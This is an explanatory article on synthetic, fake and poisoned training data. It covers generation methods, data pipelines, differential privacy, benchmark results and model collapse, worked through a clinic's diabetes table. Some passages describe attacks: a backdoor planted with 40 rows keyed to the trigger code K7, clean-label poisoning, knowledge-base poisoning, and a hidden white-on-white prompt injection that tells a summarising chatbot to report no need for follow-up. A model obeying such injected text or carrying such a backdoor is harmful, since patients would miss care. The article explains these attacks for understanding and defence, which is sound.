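# Synthetic data and poisoned data in AI training: what each is, and what deliberate corruption can do

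## What do "synthetic", "fake" and "poisoned" data mean?

Synthetic data comes from rules, a simulation or a model rather than from records of real events or text written by people. Poisoned data is training examples that someone has deliberately added or altered to change what an AI model learns, against the wishes of whoever trains it. Both can end up in training data, and people call both "fake". But "synthetic" describes where data comes from and "poisoned" describes the intent behind it, so a single record can be both, either or neither.

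### How a model learns from examples

Suppose a clinic keeps a table of 2,000 patients. Each row lists a patient's age, their fasting blood sugar, a code for the practice that referred them, and whether a doctor diagnosed diabetes after further tests. The clinic wants a model that predicts the diagnosis from the other three columns. The table is the model's training set, the examples it learns from.

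The model starts as a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, set to more or less random values. A training program feeds in some rows, compares the model's predictions with the doctors' diagnoses and computes an error. It then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many passes over the table, the average error is low. The model learns that high blood sugar points to diabetes because this reduces the error, without anyone having to write down the rule. It will also learn any other pattern that reduces the error, including one that exists only because of how the table was made.

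A language model learns in the same way from text. Its basic task is to predict the next token, usually a word or part of one. Engineers often evaluate a model by its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts a text. Training usually has two main stages, which Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) define in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a terminology for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns general patterns from vast amounts of unlabelled material, mostly text from the web. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens to make good use of the computing power. Fine-tuning then adapts the model to a task or a manner of behaving, using a much smaller set of examples that people choose more carefully, such as exemplary answers to users'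 questions.

### Synthetic data

In *Synthetic Data*, an Alan Turing Institute report for the Royal Society, Jordon, Houssiau and colleagues (2022) found no widely accepted definition of the term and proposed their own: data that a purpose-built mathematical model or algorithm generates to solve a data-science task. They contrast it with real data, which comes from systems in the world, such as financial transactions or medical tests. NIST's glossary entry for *synthetic data generation* is narrower, describing a process that starts from "seed data" and produces artificial data with some of the same statistical characteristics. Data from a simulation of bank customers that was never fitted to a bank's records therefore fits Jordon and colleagues' definition but not NIST's.

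Chatbot output is the other borderline case. An essay that a chatbot writes for a student does not quite fit the description "purpose-built", but *The Use of Synthetic Data to Train AI Models* (2023) counts whatever large language models produce as synthetic. Kalyan Veeramachaneni, an MIT researcher who co-founded a synthetic-data company, agrees in MIT News' *3 Questions* (2025) that asking a language model a question draws synthetic data from it. The broad sense is more useful for AI training, since a student's chatbot essay can end up in a training set just as easily as one that a laboratory ordered. When one model's output trains another, researchers call the generating model the teacher and the learning model the student. The definition also affects estimates of quantity. MIT News cites an estimate that over 60 percent of the data in AI applications in 2024 was synthetic, but acknowledges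 that firm numbers are hard to find. Without a stated definition, it is unclear what that figure includes.

The clinic could make a synthetic table by fitting a program to its 2,000 rows and using it to generate 2,000 new ones. No new row describes a patient, but blood sugar still tends to rise with age, and high readings still go with diabetes. The clinic might share such a table with a university that isn't allowed to see the original. The table still carries information from the real rows, so MIT News goes too far in describing synthetic data as free of information from real-world sources. Jordon and colleagues warn that generators can memorise the records they learn from and reproduce them. Outliers are also a problem, they write, because a synthetic table of personal wealth will either misstate the figures for the very rich or risk exposing a multi-billionaire. A clinic with one patient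 aged 104 has the same problem.

The quality of the synthetic table depends on what its makers assumed about patients. Cofone, Strandburg and Tilmes (2026) argue in *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law* that such assumptions matter at least as much as the amount of collected data behind a dataset. A program can derive reliable data from the rules of a game or the law of gravity with almost no observations, while bad assumptions can spoil data that comes directly from observations. Jordon and colleagues are more doubtful about generators built without real data, because the output of such generators reflects only the chosen configuration and cannot support reliable conclusions about the world. The two positions are compatible if reliability depends on how well the rules are known. We know all the rules of chess but not everything about how diabetes works, so the clinic would be unwise to simulate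 its patients from theory alone.

### What people mean by "fake data"

The everyday phrase "fake data" covers at least three things, and it is worth saying which one is meant.

Software developers use "fake data" to mean placeholder records. A clinic testing a new booking system, for example, needs patient records but doesn't want to use real ones. Jordon and colleagues note that records for software tests must be semantically correct but need not be statistically correct. Dates must be possible and a discharge cannot precede an admission, but half the test patients could be 97 years old. Jordon and colleagues also mention OpenSafely, a platform for research on health records, where analysts develop their code on dummy data before running it once on the real records. Placeholder records deceive nobody if they are used only to develop and test software, but a thousand 97-year-old patients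 in the training set of a diagnostic model would do unintended damage.

Fabricated records are made-up records that somebody passes off as real, such as fifty appointments that an employee invents to bill an insurer. The same rows could be innocent placeholders on a test server, where nobody claims they are real.

The third meaning is false content, which covers untrue articles, posts or answers, whoever wrote them. Machines produce some of it by accident. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) treats hallucination, in which a model confidently produces wrong or unsupported statements, as mainly a reliability problem because it involves no active attacker. People also produce false content deliberately. According to *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025), troll farms put untruthful material before millions of readers every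 month.

Engineers also use "fake" in a milder sense, meaning only that a machine made the sample. The *Glossary of Terms* from GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, describes a common family of generators in which one network proposes samples while another tries to detect the "fakes". *Synthetic Data* (2020), a separate paper from the Turing Institute report with the same main title, questions what makes data points fake if a real dataset has shaped them, and urges care in calling them fake.

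### Poisoned data

Vassilev and colleagues define data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data, by inserting or modifying examples. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) adds that the ordinary learning procedure then ends up optimising the adversary's objective. The attacker does not need to break into the training program, which runs as designed on the corrupted data.

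In the clinic's case, suppose an attacker plants 40 rows in the table. All have high blood sugar, all carry the referral code K7, and all have the diagnosis "no diabetes". The training program now lowers this sum:

total error = error on the 2,000 recorded rows + error on the 40 planted rows

Unlearning the link between blood sugar and diabetes would greatly increase the error on the recorded rows. A better way to lower the total error is to keep that link and add an exception for K7. If the model learns this exception, it will diagnose most patients as well as before but miss diabetes in patients from that practice. A hidden behaviour like this is called a backdoor, and the word, phrase or pattern that sets it off is its trigger, in this case the code K7.

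The poison rate is the share of the training set that is poisoned. Here it is 40 out of 2,040, or about 2 percent. Unlike the number of poisoned examples, the rate depends on the size of the training set. If the clinic had 200,000 patients, the same 40 rows would make up about 0.02 percent.

Typing errors can corrupt the same table without poisoning it, as when a receptionist enters 82 for a blood sugar of 8.2 or puts a diagnosis in the wrong row. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) distinguishes noise from poisoning by who selects the damaged examples. In noise, chance determines which examples are open to corruption as the data is generated, while in poisoning an adversary picks the targets, within a limit on how much they can corrupt. 40 planted rows can therefore do more harm than 40 typing errors, because random errors tend to push the model in different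 directions while the planted rows all push it the same way. Still, a receptionist who always misreads one doctor's handwriting may do more harm than a clumsy attacker, even though those errors aren't poisoning.

Model collapse, which also involves no attacker, is the loss of variety and accuracy that occurs when models train, generation after generation, on the output of earlier models. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) distinguishes it from poisoning because collapse generally comes from drift in the data, while poisoning comes from deliberate manipulation. "Contamination" usually means something different from poisoning. GovTech uses it for test questions that leak into the training set, which makes a model score better than it should.

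The adversary is anyone working against the people who train the model, whatever their motives. A campaigner who plants rows to wreck the clinic's model because she considers it unjust is poisoning the data, even if the cause is good. Vassilev and colleagues describe privacy auditors who put canaries, which are artificial and easily recognisable examples, into a training set and then check whether the model repeats them. Canaries are synthetic, false and added on purpose, but they are not poison when the auditors work on behalf of the people who train the model.

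### Origin, accuracy and intent

Three facts about a piece of training data can thus occur in any combination: who or what made it, whether it is accurate, and whether somebody intended it to harm the model.

| | People wrote or recorded it | A program or model made it |
|---|---|---|
| **Accurate, no harm intended** | The clinic's table, as staff correctly recorded it | Chess positions and legal moves that a program derives from the rules |
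| **Inaccurate, no harm intended** | Typing errors in the clinic's table | A chatbot's wrong answer about insulin, which a user posts online in good faith |
| **Accurate, harm intended** | Genuine patients from practice K7, hand-picked to mislead the model | Thousands of true case summaries from a language model, all about one drug's rare failures |
| **Inaccurate, harm intended** | The 40 planted rows, typed in by hand | False medical articles that a language model writes in bulk for web crawlers to collect |

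Poisoned data does not have to be machine-generated. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* gives the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began to post offensive tweets after exchanges with trolls and went offline after 16 hours. The paper also discusses troll farms under the heading of data poisoning, which stretches the term. A troll farm that writes posts to deceive voters intends to harm its readers, and a model that later trains on those posts takes in false content that nobody aimed at it. The same posts would be poison if the farm wrote them so that a model would absorb them.

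Poisoned data can also be true. Some patients have high blood sugar on the day of the test but turn out not to have diabetes. An attacker at practice K7 could send the clinic only those patients' records. Every entry would be true, but the model might still learn that the code K7 is a sign of health. Researchers have studied a similar attack, called a clean-label attack. *SAGE* (2026) describes an attacker who alters an example's features but not its label, so that the example still matches its label and passes an inspection that would catch a wrong label.

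True records can also mislead without any attacker. Cofone and colleagues discuss Amazon's attempt to build a program that ranked job applicants. The program learned from earlier years' résumés, most of them from men, and marked down résumés that showed the applicant was a woman. Those earlier résumés could all have been accurate, and the collection would still have been a poor guide to who would do the job well. For synthetic data, accuracy nearly always has to mean accuracy of the collection, because a synthetic patient has no true blood sugar to check the entry against. The clinic can only check whether the patterns in the synthetic table match those among real patients.

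Inspecting the data can settle some of this, but it seldom reveals intent. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) observes that poisoned data is hard to tell from merely noisy data. A row with high blood sugar and the diagnosis "no diabetes" could be a mistake, an unusual patient or an attack. To find out which, the clinic needs the row's provenance, the record of where it came from and what was done to it.

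### Attacks that leave the training set alone

Poisoning acts while a model learns. Several other attacks act on a finished model, and news reports easily run them together with poisoning.

Prompt injection works through the model's input. A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, and Vassilev and colleagues trace many security weaknesses to this lack of separate channels. Suppose the clinic uses a chatbot to summarise referral letters, and one letter contains a line, in white type on a white background, telling the chatbot to report no need for follow-up. The chatbot may follow this instruction, but its parameters do not change, and it will summarise the next letter normally. Poisoning affects the parameters themselves, so deleting the 40 planted rows after training does not fix the model. The clinic has to retrain it or try an approximate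 method for removing the influence of particular examples.

A false page that a chatbot merely retrieves is a different case, because it need not contain any instruction. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system searches a collection of documents or the web for passages relevant to a question and gives the model both the question and the passages. If one passage gives a wrong insulin dose, the answer may repeat it. If someone corrects the page, the next answer can be right without retraining the model.

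The terms do not always follow this distinction. Vassilev and colleagues use "knowledge base poisoning" for planting documents where a retrieval system will find them, although they class it as a form of indirect prompt injection, and they describe one such attack that needs only a single document. A headline about "a single poisoned document" may therefore have nothing to do with training. A backdoor involves both training data and input, since the attacker has to corrupt the training set and then get the trigger into the finished model's input. The same web page can also be both input and training data. A chatbot may retrieve the page with the wrong insulin dose today, and a crawler may copy it into the pretraining data of next year's model, where it counts as poison if its author wrote it to corrupt a model trained on it.

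## How is synthetic training data made?

### Rules and simulations

The simplest generator is a set of handwritten rules. To teach a model addition, a programmer writes the template "What is A plus B?", and a program picks two numbers at random and computes the answer. It can produce a million correct examples in seconds. The clinic's placeholder patients can come from a similar program, which picks a name from a list and a birth date from the past century. Such data covers only the cases the programmer thought of. If the addition program picks numbers from 0 to 99, the data contains no examples that add a three-digit number.

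A simulation replaces the template with a model of how some part of the world behaves. Developers of driving software build a virtual town, fill it with cars and pedestrians, and move a virtual camera through the streets. The program computes each pixel's colour from the objects in front of the camera, so it already has the data to label that pixel, for example as part of a cyclist 14 metres away. Someone labelling photographs by hand would have to trace the cyclist's outline and guess the distance. The developers can also stage events that are too dangerous to film, such as a child running out between parked cars at dusk, and vary the child's speed and the light a thousand times. The weakness is that the virtual town differs from a real one. Rendered rain may lack the glare of real rain on a lens, and a detector trained only on rendered rain may fail on a wet road.

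### Fitting a model to a table

Rules and simulations require somebody to know how the data arises. A statistical generator takes its patterns from real records instead. Suppose the clinic wants synthetic values for two columns, age and fasting blood sugar. Its patients have a mean age of 50 with a standard deviation of 15 years, and a mean blood sugar of 6.0 with a standard deviation of 1.2. The correlation between the columns is 0.5. If both columns follow bell curves, and blood sugar rises with age along a straight line, these five numbers are the whole model. The expected blood sugar at a given age is

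6.0 + 0.5 × (1.2 / 15) × (age − 50) = 6.0 + 0.04 × (age − 50)

and individual patients scatter around that value with a standard deviation of 1.2 × √(1 − 0.5²), or about 1.04.

To make a patient, the program draws an age from the bell curve, say 62. The expected blood sugar at that age is 6.48. The program then draws a random deviation, say half a standard deviation downwards, and subtracts 0.52. The new row is "62, 5.96". After 2,000 repetitions, the synthetic table has roughly the same averages, spread and correlation as the real one.

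Because a bell curve has no lower limit, about one synthetic patient in 2,300 in this example will have a negative age. A more serious problem is that real blood sugar has a long tail of high readings from people with untreated diabetes, and this model would practically never produce a reading of 15. Practical tools therefore fit the shape of each column separately, and many use neural networks for tables with dozens of columns. They can also generate a chosen slice of the data. In MIT News, Veeramachaneni gives the example of customers who live in Ohio and bought one particular product in February or March. He also suggests that a bank with few fraudulent transactions could generate more of them to train a fraud detector. However, the extra rows follow patterns from the few real frauds, so they will probably not include a kind of fraud that the bank has never recorded.

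### Generating images

A photograph has millions of pixels, too many to model with a few averages and correlations. A generative adversarial network instead uses the two networks described earlier, a generator that turns random numbers into pictures and a discriminator that is trained to detect the fakes. Training alternates between the two, adjusting the discriminator to make fewer errors and then the generator to cause more of them.

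Developers can also make synthetic images with diffusion models. To train one, they add noise to real photographs in small steps until only noise is left, and train a network to estimate the noise at each step. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at a time. A text description can guide the process, so a developer can request a stop sign half covered in snow. Unlike the driving simulator, the model does not automatically supply a label for each pixel, and the picture may not match the description.

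### Text from language models

*Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (DatologyAI, 2025) distinguishes two ways of making text for pretraining. A model can write from what it learned in training, or it can rephrase a document it is given. The paper favours rephrasing, which DatologyAI sells, but the distinction is useful because it shows where the facts in a synthetic text come from.

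In *Nemotron-CC* (2024), Su, Kong and colleagues at the chip maker NVIDIA rephrased web pages on a large scale, using pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. A model rewrote poor pages in the style of Wikipedia to remove errors and clutter. Good pages also went through four other prompts, which asked for questions with answers, a concise version, a passage of extracted knowledge, or a list of facts. Because the page supplies the facts, a fairly small model is enough, and the team used one with 12 billion parameters.

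Rewriting good pages can be useful because repeating the same text brings diminishing returns after about four passes, according to evidence cited by Su and colleagues. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) recounts experiments in which a model trained on a fact repeated word for word as many as 100 times often still could not answer questions about it. When the fact appeared in varied wordings, the model could retrieve it.

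Writing new documents without a source page requires a stronger generator, because the facts have to come from its parameters. The DatologyAI team traces the approach to TinyStories, a 2023 project that trained small models from scratch on simple stories generated by OpenAI's GPT-4. Cosmopedia, a later open dataset, contains more than 39 million synthetic textbooks, blog posts and stories. Repeated requests for a lesson on photosynthesis will produce similar lessons, so developers vary the seed, which can be a topic, an intended reader or an extract from a web page. *From Amateur to Master* (2025) describes a method that outlines a subject and then writes textbook material for four kinds of reader, from high-school students to researchers. For five subjects, this produced about 32 million tokens. The outline lets developers trace each passage to a topic, but it does not ensure that the passage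 is accurate. The DatologyAI team warns that invented content and gaps in the generator's knowledge carry over into the new text.

For fine-tuning, developers need instructions like those users give, paired with good answers. A common method starts with a few hundred human-written instructions. A program shows a model several of them, asks for new ones, discards any that are too similar to those already collected, and then has a model answer the rest. Given "Summarise this letter in two sentences", a model might produce "List the follow-up appointments in this letter". Developers now also train models on instructions and answers before fine-tuning. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) lists synthetic instruction-style sets for general, scientific and programming tasks among the model's pretraining data.

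Distillation trains a student model on the output of a stronger teacher model. In its fullest form, the student learns to match the probability the teacher assigns to every possible next token, which requires access to those probabilities. Training on the teacher's text alone requires only the ability to send the teacher questions. If the teacher works out 17 × 24 as 340 + 68 = 408, the student can learn the method as well as the answer. *Supernova* (2025), a report on a small language model, describes a corpus of 100 billion tokens, 13 percent of which was such teacher output. Students can also pick up their teacher's mistakes and, in some cases, behaviour that an attacker planted in the teacher.

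### One page from crawl to training batch

*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) includes several synthetic versions of one web page, which Common Crawl copied in May 2013. The page is about Paul Revere Williams, a Los Angeles architect who in 1923 became the first Black member of the American Institute of Architects. This section uses other developers' methods to describe the steps before and after the rewriting.

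The page arrives as web code, full of menus and links, and a program has to extract the article. Su and colleagues got about 29 percent more high-quality tokens from one extractor than from another. They then kept only English text and scored each page with three classifiers, taking the highest of the three scores. When they listed the 1,000 websites that contributed most to each of two classifiers' selections, only 368 sites were on both lists. A biography that one classifier rates as uneducational may therefore still qualify through another.

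The next step is to write the prompt. Niklaus and colleagues used four prompts, one each for a mathematical word problem with a worked solution, a list of frequently asked questions, a table with a question about it, and a tutorial. Their generator was SmolLM2, which has only 1.7 billion parameters. Su and colleagues cut long pages into segments at this stage because their model tended to oversimplify long texts.

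The results for the Williams page are uneven. The "word problem" asks who Williams was and contains no mathematics. The "frequently asked questions" contain no questions. The table lists seven celebrity clients, but the answer below it names eight, adding the entertainer Danny Thomas. Another version also lists him as a client, so his name probably came from the page, but a student that learns from this example is still trained on an answer that does not match its table.

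Filtering removes some bad output. Su and colleagues deleted unfinished texts and texts shorter than 50 tokens, and stripped stock openings such as "Here is a paraphrased version:". These filters would not catch the faults in the Williams texts. Niklaus and colleagues found that 23 percent of SmolLM2's supposed mathematics problems had no digits. A filter that required a digit would remove those problems, but it would keep the biography, which contains dates.

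Developers also look for overlap with the tests they will later use to score the model. Niklaus and colleagues flagged any document that shared a run of ten words or tokens with a test item. They found 735 such documents per billion tokens in their rephrased text, compared with 841 in the source pages.

Su and colleagues removed exact duplicates and near-duplicates before generating text. They report that two well-known web datasets are about 80 percent near-duplicates. Synthetic text can also be repetitive because a generator may reuse one template. Niklaus and colleagues found that 7,619 of 10,000 mathematics problems from the model Qwen 3 began with the same ten characters. A filter that compares whole documents may miss this repetition. It should also keep all four Williams texts, which repeat the same facts in different words, as rephrasing is meant to do.

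The last step is to combine the synthetic texts with real ones. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) uses one stream of real documents in random order and another of their rephrased versions along with the originals. A program joins the documents in each stream end to end and cuts the result into pieces of equal length. A preset fraction of the pieces in each training batch comes from the synthetic stream. Su and colleagues instead attach the generated questions and answers to the end of the passage they came from, so that the student trains on both together.

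### Why code and mathematics suit the method

A program can often reject wrong answers in code and mathematics, though no program can reliably check whether a generated biography of Williams is true. Suppose a developer asks a model for a function that returns the median of a list. The correct result for 3, 1, 2 is 2, and for 4, 1, 3, 2 it is 2.5. A function that takes one of the middle numbers passes the first test but fails the second, so the checking program deletes it. Checking a solution takes much less computation than producing one, so even an unreliable generator is useful. If a model is right one time in five and the developer samples 20 independent solutions, the chance that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99 percent.

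In mathematics, a program can compare a final number with a known answer, although a wrong argument sometimes leads to the right number. A stricter method is to have the model write its proof in a formal language, which a proof checker accepts only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Even a valid proof may prove a statement other than the one the developer intended, and a function may pass every test and still crash on an empty list.

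Developers may not check all the synthetic data that they could. *dQwen3.5* (2026) lists 14 subsets of training data and describes two as code that passed a check when it was run. It does not describe the synthetic code reviews and rewritten programs in the same mixture that way. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) lists other kinds of synthetic code data, such as summaries, commit messages and translations between programming languages. A test suite can check a translated program but not a summary. In the mathematics problems that Niklaus and colleagues audited, between 57 and 79 percent of the equations were correct, depending on the generator. A short program could have removed the incorrect ones, though these figures do not show how much such errors harm a student model.

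When no exact test exists, developers rely on judgement, usually a model's. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes translating English documents into twelve Indian languages. A translation enters the dataset only if it passes a quality check, either at once or after a rewrite. People read only a sample of the documents, to improve the prompts and checks. A model that judges translations may miss the same mistakes that the translating model makes, a risk that exact tests avoid because their results don't depend on anyone's command of the language.

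### How much synthetic text do recent models use?

The Nemotron-CC dataset contains 6.3 trillion tokens, of which 1.9 trillion, or 30 percent, are synthetic (NVIDIA's *Announcing Nemotron-CC* rounds this to about 2 trillion). DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for a 20-trillion-token training mixture, according to *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026). About 6.5 trillion of these are rephrased English web text, 1 trillion are in other languages and 0.8 trillion are code. If the mixture included all the synthetic tokens, they made up about 40 percent of it. Trinity Large was trained on 17 trillion tokens from that mixture.

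Other reports are harder to interpret because they count real and synthetic text together. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), filtered and synthetic web pages make up about 49 percent of the tokens in the first phase of pretraining and 38 percent in the second, with no separate figure for the synthetic part. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model trained on 12.5 trillion tokens, about 70 percent of them from NVIDIA's public collection, which also mixes real and synthetic text. One company's synthetic text can therefore end up in other companies' models. The boundary between real and synthetic text is also uncertain. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) uses "semi-synthetic" for augmented web pages and for generated solutions to existing problems, and "fully synthetic" only for tasks and solutions that a program generated from scratch. By that standard, most of Nemotron-CC's synthetic text is only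 semi-synthetic.

There is even less evidence about the best-known commercial models. The DatologyAI team lists GPT-5, Grok and Kimi K2 among the models whose developers report substantial use of rephrasing or gains from it, but doesn't say how much of their training data is synthetic. A synthetic share of a third or more is therefore well documented for some open models but only a guess for most closed ones. Cost is unlikely to keep developers from using synthetic data on this scale. Niklaus and colleagues generated 486 billion tokens in about 14,700 GPU-hours, or roughly six days on 100 GPUs.

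### Checking the data before use

Before the clinic gives its synthetic table to the university, it should check whether the table resembles the real one. An analyst usually starts by plotting the distribution of each column for real and synthetic patients side by side, then comparing correlations and the frequencies of combinations, such as diabetes among women over 70. Checking columns one at a time is not enough, because it misses relationships between them. Shuffling the blood sugar column of the real table, for example, would leave every single-column plot unchanged but remove the link between blood sugar and age.

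A more practical test is to train on synthetic data and test on real data. Before fitting the generator, the clinic sets aside the records of 500 real patients. It trains one diagnostic model on the synthetic table and another on the remaining real records, then tests both on the 500. If the synthetic-trained model diagnoses 84 percent correctly and the other 86 percent, the synthetic table has kept most of what this task needs. It may still be useless for another task, such as predicting kidney disease. Veeramachaneni recommends judging synthetic data separately for each application, and his group has published a library of metrics for the purpose.

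The clinic must also check whether the table leaks real records. One check measures the distance from each synthetic row to its nearest neighbour among the patients used for fitting, and among an equally large group of patients kept out. If the synthetic rows are consistently closer to the patients used for fitting, the generator has probably memorised some of them. Another check simulates an attacker who has a person's details and tries to work out from the synthetic table whether that person's record was in the original. This test can miss leaks, because a more skilled attacker may succeed where the simulated one failed.

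### Why synthetic data isn't automatically private

A generator that copied random rows from the clinic's table would match every distribution and do very well on the diagnostic test, but it would expose real patients. Real generators fall somewhere between this and the five-number model above, and those that reproduce finer detail tend to reveal more about individuals. Rephrased text carries a similar risk. Su and colleagues told their model to preserve concrete details such as numbers. That is sensible for the height of a mountain, but it could also preserve somebody's telephone number.

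Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the output. Let D and D′ be two tables that differ in one record, M the generating procedure with its random choices, and S any set of possible outputs. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such choice,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Suppose that without the record of the clinic's 104-year-old patient, the synthetic table would have a 2 percent chance of containing anyone over 100. If ε is 1 and δ is 0, including her record can multiply that chance by at most 2.72, to about 5.4 percent, so seeing someone that old in the table reveals little about her. If ε is 5, the multiplier is 148, which puts the limit above 100 percent and makes it meaningless here. The small number δ allows for a slight chance that the guarantee fails.

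One way to meet this condition is to count the patients in each combination of age band, blood sugar band and diagnosis, add random noise to the counts, and generate rows from the noisy counts. With ε at 1, a standard form of noise typically changes a count by one or two. That hardly affects a group of 300 patients, but a group of one may come out as zero or three. The noise that protects the 104-year-old also makes the data least accurate for people like her. GovTech Singapore's *Challenges And Risks in Synthetic Data* notes this loss of accuracy for rare events, outliers and minority groups, and adds that it is worst in small datasets.

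GovTech Singapore cites Israel's sharing of medical data as evidence that the method works in practice, but notes that there is no general agreement on an acceptable ε and that a faulty implementation can undermine the guarantee. It advises publishers to state both parameters and what counts as one record. If the clinic protects individual visits rather than patients, a patient with thirty visits has much weaker protection than the published ε suggests.

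## When does synthetic data improve a model, and when does it harm one?

Synthetic text has helped most in experiments where one model rephrased real documents and a second model trained on a mixture of the rephrased text and ordinary web text. It has done the most damage in experiments where each new model trained only on the previous model's output. Developers mostly work between these extremes, and researchers disagree about how much damage to expect in such cases.

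### Rephrased pages and generated textbooks

In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 language models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. For the main comparison, a 7-billion-parameter model rewrote web pages in clear, Wikipedia-like English, turned them into questions and answers, or wrote textbook chapters on topics drawn from the web. The team trained models on web text alone, on each kind of synthetic text alone, and on mixtures. They then measured each model's loss, the average error in predicting the next token, on real English text from other collections.

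At larger data budgets, models trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on web text, and training on textbooks alone gave a notably higher loss. Models trained on one third textbooks and two thirds web text had a lower loss than web-only models after about 20 billion tokens, but models trained on two thirds textbooks still had a higher loss.

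These speed-ups are less dramatic than they sound. The team described the loss with the curve

L(D) = B / D^β + E

where D is the number of training tokens, E is the loss that would remain with unlimited data, and B and β describe how the rest shrinks. If β were 0.3, halving the first term would take 2^(1/0.3), or about ten times as much data. A student that learns "ten times faster" may therefore end up with only a modestly lower loss. The baseline was also weak, because it consisted of Common Crawl pages that nobody had filtered for quality. Rewriting a cluttered page removes some of the same rubbish as filtering does, so developers who already filter their web text should probably expect a smaller gain.

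A finer search using about 400 of the models found that the best share of Wikipedia-like text was about 30 percent. For textbooks, the best share was often below 5 percent in small training runs but rose in larger ones. When the team extrapolated its curves to bigger models, synthetic text looked less attractive than it had for small ones. Results from models of 3 billion parameters can't establish how far that trend continues.

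### Which kind of rewriting works best?

Niklaus and colleagues held the source pages constant and varied the instructions to the generator. Their standard student had 1.2 billion parameters and trained on 21 billion tokens, half of them rephrased and half from good web pages. They scored it on twelve tests of knowledge, reading, reasoning and mathematics. The best of four web datasets, used alone, gave an average score of 13.77 out of 100. Their own four formats all beat it when mixed with web text:

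| Format of the rephrased text | Rephrased text only | Half rephrased, half web |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problem | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Table with a question | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| Frequently asked questions | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorial | 12.32 | 14.30 |

Scores varied by less than half a point across random seeds, so the mathematics format's lead is unlikely to be due to chance. Plain paraphrase did worse. Su and colleagues' Wikipedia-style prompt scored 13.14, below the best web dataset, while their question-and-answer prompt scored 14.58. Kang and colleagues found a benefit from Wikipedia-like rewriting, but they compared it with unfiltered pages, a weaker baseline.

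Part of the gain may come from practice with the kinds of questions on the tests. The table format raised the score on one reading test by almost 19 points, but on HellaSwag, which tests the ability to pick the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene, it scored 7.66 against 9.25 for the best web dataset. Niklaus and colleagues warn against confusing the general quality of training data with its resemblance to test formats. This practice effect may also explain why they found the best synthetic share to be between 60 and 80 percent, at least twice the figure from Kang and colleagues, who measured how well a student predicts ordinary prose, a task for which ordinary web pages are good preparation.

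Increasing the generator's size beyond 1 billion parameters generally helped little. With the mathematics prompt, a generator of 270 million parameters gave a score of 13.80, one of 1 billion gave 15.31 and one of 27 billion gave 14.76. Similarly, a student with 6.2 billion parameters gained 2.46 points when the generator grew from 270 million to 1 billion parameters, but only 0.21 more when it grew to 12 billion. A complicated prompt that asked the generator to plan before rewriting did benefit from 4 billion parameters. Kang and colleagues found that gains stopped at a larger size. A generator with 8 billion parameters beat one with 3 billion, but one with 70 billion was no better, and was worse for Wikipedia-like text. These results are for rephrasing, and a small generator might still write poor textbooks.

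DatologyAI reports larger gains for BeyondWeb, its own collection of rephrased text. According to *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining*, a model with 8 billion parameters needed 23.2 billion tokens of BeyondWeb data to match its performance with 180 billion tokens of RedPajama, an open web dataset with little filtering, a 7.7-fold speed-up. Against a mixture that included Nemotron-CC's best synthetic text, the speed-up was 2.7-fold. DatologyAI sells data curation, so it has a commercial interest in these figures. The comparison also favoured BeyondWeb because it started from carefully selected pages, while the rival synthetic datasets made up only 40 percent of their mixtures and the rest was random RedPajama pages. Some of the 7.7-fold speed-up therefore reflects better page selection rather than better rewriting.

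A smaller experiment in the same paper gives better evidence of why rewriting works. A model with 8 billion parameters summarised web pages, and models trained on half summaries and half web text then answered about 47 percent of test questions correctly. That was roughly the same as models trained with Cosmopedia's textbooks, which came from a much larger generator. Models trained on the same web text twice scored 45.5 percent. Much of the benefit of a generated textbook may therefore come from packing more information into each token, which a smaller model can do by summarising.

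### How repeated copying loses variety

All these experiments trained only one generation of students. Model collapse occurs when students generate the training data for new students. The simplest example needs no neural network. We draw 100 readings from the clinic's bell curve for blood sugar, which has a mean of 6.0 and a standard deviation of 1.2, and fit a new bell curve to them. Then we discard those readings, draw 100 more from the new curve, fit another curve to them, and so on.

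The usual way to fit the curve is maximum likelihood, which picks the mean and variance that make the observed readings most probable. For n readings x₁ to xₙ with average x̄, the fitted variance is

s² = (1/n) × Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

On average this is slightly too small, because it measures distances from the readings' own average instead of the true mean μ. The difference follows from the identity

Σ(xᵢ − μ)² = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² + n(x̄ − μ)²

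If the true variance is σ², the left side averages nσ². The average of n readings has a variance of σ²/n, so the last term averages σ². That leaves (n − 1)σ² for the middle term, and dividing by n gives

expected s² = (1 − 1/n) × σ²

With 100 readings, the expected variance falls by 1 percent in each generation. After 100 generations it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, of the original. A curve with that variance has a standard deviation of about 0.73 instead of 1.2. If the mean has stayed at 6.0, typical patients look much as before, but readings above 8.4, which mark the patients who most need a doctor, have fallen from 1 patient in 44 to about 1 in 2,100.

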